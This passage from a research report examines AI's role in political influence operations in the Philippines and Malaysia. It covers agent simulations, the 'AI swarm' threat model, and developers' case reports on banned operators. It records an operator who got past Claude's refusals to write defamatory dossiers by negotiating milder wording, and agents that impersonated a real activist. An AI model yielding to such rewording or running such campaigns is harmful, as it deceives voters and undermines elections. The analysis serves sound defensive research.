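| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The operators promoted one another nearly as much when they only knew who their teammates were as when they planned together regularly. They also arrived at tactics that Philippine teams use, such as boosting posts that were already doing well and repeating agreed phrases. More coordination brought more re-shares but not a more varied audience.

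It is unclear how little instruction the agents needed to coordinate. Orlando and colleagues write that the agents had no explicit guidelines for coordination, but in the appendix they say the prompt for agents that knew their teammates included "explicit instructions for coordination". Even so, writing one paragraph of instructions is much less work than briefing a team on WhatsApp every morning.

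The simulation tells us much less about reach, because its design gave the operators an audience. They made up a fifth of all accounts, whereas monitors of Malaysia's 2022 election attributed 2.6 per cent of the messages they collected to suspicious accounts. Each agent's feed could show up to 100 posts a round, half of them chosen at random from accounts it did not follow, so agents saw posts even from operators without followers. The simulation also had no platform removing accounts, and no client changing the brief or wanting to keep its name out of the news.

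The same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated both the operators and the ordinary users who were their audience. The experiment with three peer comments paired each of its 391 human participants with a language model meant to predict that person's response, and the predictions were poor. A simulated voter adopting a hashtag is therefore weak evidence that a real voter would.

*IO Factory* (2026) describes a more elaborate simulation that follows a campaign from start to finish. A feed determines which posts become visible, and civilians may reinterpret or pass on what they see. The paper's main question is whether researchers can represent an AI-run campaign in a form they can trace and inspect. The simulation could help them test ways of detecting campaigns, but its civilians are also simulated, so it does not measure how real people respond.

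### The argument about swarms

Schroeder and colleagues make the most ambitious case for the importance of AI in a January 2026 article in *Science*, and their case is about coordination rather than writing. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. In a shorter essay, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst write that a swarm acts "less like a megaphone and more like a coordinated social organism".

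The argument starts from people's habit of treating others' opinions as evidence. If 50 neighbours independently complain about a mayor, a sensible person takes that more seriously than one complaint. A swarm could place 50 invented neighbours in different groups, give each a distinct voice and have them chat about other things for months. Readers would then mistake one client's message for 50 independent opinions. Human teams do this too, but their workers get tired, go off shift and make mistakes such as "I'm so relax". Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to map social networks and identify the communities that are easiest to influence.

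They say the harms depend on how platforms, governments and the public respond. The experiments support parts of the argument by showing that a few comments can change what public opinion appears to be and that agents can support one another with little help. None shows the whole sequence working on real people.

Simon and Altay's objection that people are hard to persuade matters less here, because a swarm can discourage opponents or mislead politicians about public opinion without converting anyone. A bigger difficulty is that thousands of characters need thousands of accounts that survive, and Reddit caught most of the 34 that the Zurich team ran. The simulated operators also left traces of the kind platforms look for. Their posts scored about 0.9 on a measure of similarity, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users, even though both groups ran on the same model. But they had not been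 told to hide, as a real operator would tell them to do.

Testing messages also requires an audience. Suppose 1 per cent of viewers respond to a post and a new wording would double that rate. By the standard formula, a tester needs about 2,300 viewers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Facebook accounts of InfinitUs, the Chinese embassy's contractor in Manila, had about 160 friends each. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms running millions of small tests, but a million tests of this kind would require 4.6 billion views. More efficient methods would need fewer, and a swarm could reach more viewers by posting in busy threads, but it would still learn slowly if hardly anyone saw its posts.

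AI agents could change this by building audiences over several years. Georgina, the influencer in Manila, spent years gaining followers with cheerful quotes, and an agent could post similar quotes on a thousand pages for just as long. If platforms didn't remove those pages and people chose to follow them, audiences would become cheaper, and AI would have eased the shortage that clients now pay influencers to solve.

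Schroeder and colleagues also describe the opposite possibility, that if AI-written posts fill people's feeds, readers and ranking algorithms may rely more on signs of trust such as follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Philippine page owners with an established following could then charge more, and clients might pay them much of what they had saved on writing.

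## AI developers' case reports: operations caught using language models

Two AI companies have described how operators targeting the Philippines or Malaysia used their commercial language models. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that it had banned ChatGPT accounts connected to a Philippine marketing firm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that it had banned an account behind a platform for manipulating Malaysian voters. A developer can see an operator's instructions, drafts and sales pitches, sometimes before anything appears online, so its records are the best evidence of which tasks operators give to a model.

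Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published in 2020. An operation in Category One stays in one community on one platform. In Category Two, it either spreads on only one platform or appears on several without spreading beyond its own accounts. In Category Three, real users spread it on several platforms. Mainstream media carry its content in Category Four, and celebrities repeat it in Category Five. In Category Six, the operation provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. The scale measures how far content spreads, not how many people see or believe it.

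### High Five in the Philippines

OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) connects the Philippine accounts to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company. The accounts' users gave ChatGPT social media posts about political events, especially ones involving President Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write large batches of comments on each theme, typically no more than ten words long, in English or Taglish, a mix of Tagalog and English. ChatGPT also drafted sales pitches and statistical analyses of the operation, which OpenAI thinks were meant for a current client and possible future ones.

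The pitches described five TikTok channels for promoting the president's agenda. OpenAI found these channels, which seem to have started posting in mid-February 2025, about three months before the midterm elections. All five posted the same videos with different captions, and dozens of other TikTok accounts posted the generated comments underneath. On Facebook, the comments appeared under news reports from mainstream outlets such as ABS-CBN News, which had no apparent connection to the operation. The comments typically praised Marcos or criticised Vice President Sara Duterte. Some called her "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*.

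The operation posted at least thousands of comments. Most of those OpenAI found received no likes, replies or shares, and the rest received only single-digit numbers of them. OpenAI put the operation in Category Two.

However, likes are a poor measure of whether the operators succeeded on Facebook. The operators wrote in their prompts that they wanted to flood the comment sections, and a comment can help do that even if nobody responds to it. OpenAI does not say what share of the visible comments came from the operation, but it judged the flooding "at best, partially successful". On TikTok, the comments could make the five channels look busier, but only to people who had already found the videos.

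ChatGPT probably saved the firm little money. One person writing 15 comments an hour, the rate assumed in the cost calculation, would produce 3,000 in a 200-hour month. If the operation used 10,000 comments, writing them by hand would have taken one person a little over three months and cost about 100,000 pesos at an entry-level troll's wage. The troll manager Bayawan valued 500 fake accounts at the same amount. The real saving may have been smaller, because ten-word comments are quick to write.

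OpenAI does not name a client, and its account includes no response from Comm&Sense. The comments favoured Marcos, but that does not show that he or his office paid for them. An ally or a wealthy supporter could have paid, or the firm could have started the channels to impress potential customers. The firm also asked ChatGPT to write ordinary commercial marketing, which fits a public relations firm with several clients, like the firms that organised campaigns in Manila in 2016. OpenAI believes the same people tried several times to return after the ban.

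### A platform for Malaysian elections

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes a much more ambitious product. Anthropic says it found clear links between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that allegedly sold access to it. The operator presented the platform as a defence against disinformation, but advertised it in its own documentation as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

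The operator used Claude to build a system for profiling and targeting voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The system combined census and election data with millions of voter records and concentrated on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects. Claude also helped build software that managed more than 1,000 fake X accounts, and dashboards that counted the likes and views those accounts generated for each target. One dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for a senior government official's account. Anthropic could not verify that number, which came from the operator's own tools.

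A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse supplied some of the content. The operator collected articles from real Malaysian outlets, had Claude rewrite them and published them under invented bylines. The site also carried material from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without attribution. Separately, the operator produced dossiers containing false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude looked for evidence to support allegations against named people and found none.

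Claude refused some requests, in one case after identifying a dossier as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. The refusals evidently slowed the operator down, but Anthropic does not estimate by how much.

Users of the platform could set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw one request for a million views on the account of the sitting prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. Artificial views raise the view count without adding readers. Someone who wanted more Malaysians to see Anwar's posts could have advertised them instead. At the price the NATO centre paid for advertisements in 2025, a million real views would cost around €630, though political advertisements on X might cost more or face stricter checks. Artificial views are more useful for making an account look popular or for showing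 a customer a high view count.

Anthropic put the operation in Category Two because it found assets on several platforms but no evidence that real communities had taken up the content. The operation may not have had long to find readers, since Malaysia Pulse's web address was registered only on 10 May 2026 and a linked YouTube channel had posted just one video.

### Denials and an unidentified customer

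BBS denies being involved in the operation, knowing about it or approving it, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). Anthropic published technical details of the network, including web domains and fake accounts, but did not explain how it had linked them to BBS. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging which company is right.

Anthropic also reported that the operator had pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, but found no evidence that it had succeeded. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) goes slightly further and calls the attempt unsuccessful. Haizan's *Laporan Anthropic* (2026) quotes the regulator's denial of 11 September, which said that the activities were not part of its functions or mandate and that it had taken no part in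 them. The denial is compatible with Anthropic's account, since a company can pursue a contract with an agency that has no interest in one.

Nobody has publicly identified a paying customer. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not name one. The request for a million views would have benefited Anwar's account, but that is not evidence that he or anyone around him made the request. A supporter could have made it, or a company hoping to sell to the government could have made it to demonstrate its product on the prime minister's account.

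The disclosure worried Anwar's partners in Barisan Nasional. Neow Choo Seong, the coalition's communications director, asked why a private technology company had found the operation before the Malaysian authorities, and called for the regulator, the police and the national cybersecurity agency to investigate jointly. UMNO's information chief, Azalina Othman Said, said there was no evidence so far that the operation had changed any votes, but wanted to know who had funded it. She also warned people not to mistake a flood of comments for majority opinion (*The Straits Times' ‘Many comments don’t mean many people’ (2026)*), though UMNO had itself spent years organising people to write such comments.

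By 18 November the government had asked Anthropic for information about the operation, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026).

### What the models replaced

The two operations used language models for different parts of the work:

| Input | High Five | Malaysian platform |
|---|---|---|
| Client | A presumed client, whom OpenAI does not name | None identified |
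| Broker | Comm&Sense, according to OpenAI | BBS, according to Anthropic, though BBS denies involvement |
| Planning | ChatGPT suggested themes for replies | Claude helped to build the constituency targeting |
| Text | ChatGPT wrote short comments | Claude rewrote news and worked on the dossiers |
| Running accounts | OpenAI mentions no use of ChatGPT for this | Claude helped to build and run the management software |
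| Accounts | Dozens on TikTok, and others on Facebook | More than 1,000 on X |
| Audience | Readers of news outlets' threads and viewers of five new channels | No evidence of one beyond the operation's own accounts |

In High Five, ChatGPT mostly did the writing that a campaign would otherwise give to its lowest-paid workers. It also did a little of the strategist's job, choosing themes and drafting the pitches. Somebody still had to obtain the accounts and find a client. The Facebook part depended on readers whom ABS-CBN and other outlets had attracted.

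The firm used newly written comments in the same election season that the journalist Regine Cabato saw other Philippine campaigns return to pasted ones. It may have wanted the comments to look more natural, or simply found that varying them took almost no effort. Easily generated text therefore seems to have changed how at least one firm worked, even though the results were poor. The comments also show that ChatGPT could write usable Taglish, at least ten words at a time. Sustaining the long-running characters whose language worried the strategists in Manila would be much harder.

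The Malaysian operator used Claude more for programming and data analysis than for writing comments, so Musser's calculation, which covers only the cost of writing, would miss most of the saving. In the earlier example of a team that spent half its time writing, the wage bill fell by 35 per cent. If the team spent another 30 per cent of its time handling accounts, and software cut that cost by 70 per cent too, the bill would fall by 56 per cent. These shares are invented, but they illustrate why agents that run accounts could save a client more than a chatbot that only writes comments.

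Software also changes who can sell the service. A company in Istanbul would once have needed many Malaysian workers to follow local politics and argue about it. The platform used electoral records and rewritten Malaysian journalism, which a foreign operator could process with far fewer people. If the platform worked, a contractor abroad could compete with a local team like Rosmah's, but the only evidence that it worked comes from dashboards the operator designed.

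The accounts were probably not the main expense. Verifying 1,000 X accounts would cost about $100 at the Cambridge index's average of 10 cents each. A thousand prepared accounts would cost about $3,600 at the 200 pesos that Bayawan thought each was worth. An audience was harder to obtain, and Anthropic found no sign that the platform had one.

### Operations in other countries

The eight other influence operations described in Anthropic's report provide a rough check on whether reach depends more on what the model does or on the channels its users already have.

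| Operation | What the operators used Claude for | Where the content appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | News articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 X accounts | Two |
| People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Articles, profiles of individuals and private conversations | The group's own media, social media accounts and Telegram chats | Two |
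| One operator in Bangladesh | Headlines, invented news stories and instructions for images | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts | Sympathetic channels on Iranian and foreign platforms | Three |
| An operator linked to United Arab Emirates officials | Reports, testimony and files on politicians and journalists | About 300 fake influencer accounts, among other outlets | Three |
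| A Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, staff contracts and posts | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
| Four people working for Russian state media | Articles, captions and voice-over scripts | Established news agencies, broadcasters and Telegram channels | Not rated |

In Kenya, the operator chose the topics, talking points and hashtags before opening Claude, and often had drafts of the tweets too. The operator then used Claude to make 50 posts sound as if different people had written them. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart. Philippine "brand advocates" did much the same work when they reworded a central message for their own groups, but with Claude one person could do all of it. The same operator also used this method for shops and consumer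 brands.

Anthropic concluded that the Kenyan campaign failed to reach or influence any real people, but the company can't know this, because people often read posts without responding. Still, there is no sign that the campaign's 50 distinct voices did better than one repeated message would have.

The Bangladeshi case shows how much one person can now produce. A single operator in a rural district wrote a program that sent Claude requests for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The operator produced at least 100 such batches, or 300 invented stories. Other software turned the material into audio and video and scheduled uploads to YouTube a month or more ahead. The stories supported the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and used simple language because the intended viewers were rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no proof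 that the party had directed or paid for them.

Once production was running, the operator needed little labour or writing skill, but the stories still had to reach villagers through Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels. Anthropic saw matching videos on several channels but could not tell which channels had published most of the output, and it found no evidence of a wider audience.

LKM Company's network published even more text, at least 8,913 articles across its fake news sites, or about 127 per site. Claude sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different readers, and the network's politics seemed to depend on who was paying. Most of the articles Anthropic checked drew little visible response. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build a real audience. The sites dated only from mid-2025, while the pages in Nic Gabunada's Philippine network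 had about two years to gain followers. The LKM network's failure is therefore good evidence that publishing many articles does not attract readers quickly, but weaker evidence about what the sites might have achieved with more time.

The Russian operators already had outlets for their material. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, which Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti published. An employee of a state outlet used it to prepare captions and scripts for live television. In the Central African Republic, the operator used Claude to write scripts and help score staff for a radio station that had already been on the air for years. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created the station in 2017.

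According to Anthropic, the widest genuine reach among all its cases came where state media distributed the content. This is consistent with Philippine strategists' practice of hiring the owners of popular pages for their existing audiences. The comparison is imperfect because state broadcasters also have professional editors, steady funding and official protection. Even an established audience did not guarantee a large response, as one Telegram post that Anthropic traced from Claude to publication had only about 2,000 views. Nobody seems to have compared the outlets' audiences before and after their staff began using Claude.

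An influence-as-a-service operation that Anthropic described in 2025 automated another job, using Claude to decide when its accounts should comment, like or share. In Malaysia, coordinators do this through WhatsApp and Telegram groups, and the agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation did something similar for themselves. Automating the job could save a coordinator's wages and help an operation respond faster to news. But the operation still needs accounts, and the benefit depends on finding posts that real people are reading.

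The People's Mojahedin operation came closest to using a model to solve the problem of finding an audience. The operators gave an agent about 8,400 of a real activist's posts as examples of his style, then had it impersonate him on Telegram and hold political conversations with his contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were talking to an agent. They had presumably trusted the activist for years, so the agent started with an audience that an invented character would have had to win. The operation's scale puts it in Category Two, but a few dozen trusting contacts inside Iran might matter more to such a group than thousands of strangers on Instagram.

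The ratings are also hard to compare for another reason. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence of a wider audience. It used similar reasoning for the Emirati operation. By Nimmo's definition, an operation on several platforms belongs in Category Two unless real users spread its content. A Category Three operation in Anthropic's report may therefore have reached no more people than a Category Two operation.

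### More output, uncertain effects

Unlike the developers' reports, Wack and colleagues' study of the propaganda site DC Weekly compares the same operation before and after it adopted AI. The site's output grew after the change, but readers in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

The study does not show that more people read the site. Showing that would require counts of real readers before and after the change, and a way to separate the effect of AI from any change in how the operators promoted their stories. LKM's network suggests that a site can double its output without gaining readers. A site can also gain many readers when someone famous repeats one of its stories, and publishing more stories creates more chances for that.

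DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns affect public opinion. The case reports strongly support her on quantity. The evidence on quality is more mixed, because operators often asked for text that took little skill to write. High Five wanted comments of ten words or fewer, and the Kenyan operator wanted 50 versions of a message that was already finished.

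DiResta's caution about public opinion is also justified, though the cases cannot show that the operations had no effect. If a flooded thread misled readers about what most people think, a poll on the issue or a count of likes might not reveal it. DiResta is writing about foreign campaigns, however. A domestic firm such as Comm&Sense should find it easier to choose subjects that local people care about, so its failure to attract engagement is more striking.

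The lack of observed effects becomes harder to explain as models improve. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study of nearly 20,000 text conversations that the UK AI Security Institute released in June 2026. AI models moved people's views about five points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Yet Tadepalli finds no evidence that this kind of AI persuasion is working outside such studies.

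This could be partly because operators seldom use models' ability to win long arguments. A ten-word comment under a news story has no room for one. A long argument also needs somebody willing to talk, and of Anthropic's nine cases, only the People's Mojahedin operation clearly held such conversations. The absence of evidence is also less reassuring for private chats than for public posts, because researchers cannot search the chats.

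Some operators have instead used AI to borrow credibility. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a plausible research institute, with papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to join. The operation's posts reached few people, but Brandt sees the institute itself as the advance because operators can reuse it. A model could produce the papers that made the institute look serious with little effort, but the experts' names were valuable because of the reputations those experts had built elsewhere.

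Researchers have started to track Google searches, a more useful measure than engagement. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes how a team at Clemson University followed false stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. Searches show that people were curious enough to look a story up, even if they didn't believe it. The same method could show whether attacks on a Malaysian or Philippine politician lead people to search for the allegations.

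### The limits of developers' evidence

Anthropic says it loses sight of an operation once the content goes live. It then depends on public posts, other companies' data and outside reporting. OpenAI faces a similar limit and noted in February 2026 that the people it catches typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts (OpenAI). A developer may therefore have a complete record of the comments a model wrote without knowing how many were posted.

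Early bans by developers, like early removals by platforms, also stop operations that might have become more successful. Anthropic's low ratings therefore partly reflect its own enforcement. High Five is stronger evidence of weak appeal because it had already posted thousands of comments.

Anthropic calls its examples the most notable and novel it has found rather than typical misuse, so the published cases probably exaggerate how sophisticated the average operation is. An ordinary Philippine office that asks a chatbot for a few greetings and insults each morning would be unlikely to be included. The cases also cannot show how common it is for operations in either country to use language models.

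Developers also choose which cases to publicise, and outsiders cannot see the ones they leave out. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that joined American arguments about AI. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that subject, though this does not make the findings wrong.

Some details are uncertain even within a single report. In its list of trends, Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered" at the United Nations Human Rights Council. In describing the same Emirati operation, however, Anthropic says only that the operator intended two people to deliver the testimony, and that it could not confirm the testimony had reached its audience. The list alone therefore suggests that the operation achieved more than Anthropic could establish.

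Operators can also move between services. The tip that led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator came from OpenAI, which had noticed people returning to its platform after a ban. Sharing tips helps companies that run their models as a service catch these operators, but a broker who downloads an openly available model and runs it privately leaves no conversations for a developer to read.

Some governments and firms already seem to be doing this. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, report that operators in Iran, China and Israel built hundreds of agents from openly available Chinese models. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts, with very little human involvement. Their sources are security researchers and unnamed American officials. Frenkel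 and colleagues call the campaigns crude.

This still goes beyond anything OpenAI or Anthropic described in the two local cases. If agents can now open Facebook accounts in large numbers, which the NATO centre's researchers could not do in 2025, AI has begun to replace some of the work that a troll manager like Bayawan did by hand. But opening an account is easier than keeping it online and gaining real followers. Meta, X and TikTok could measure whether the agents' accounts do both, but the companies that made the models cannot.
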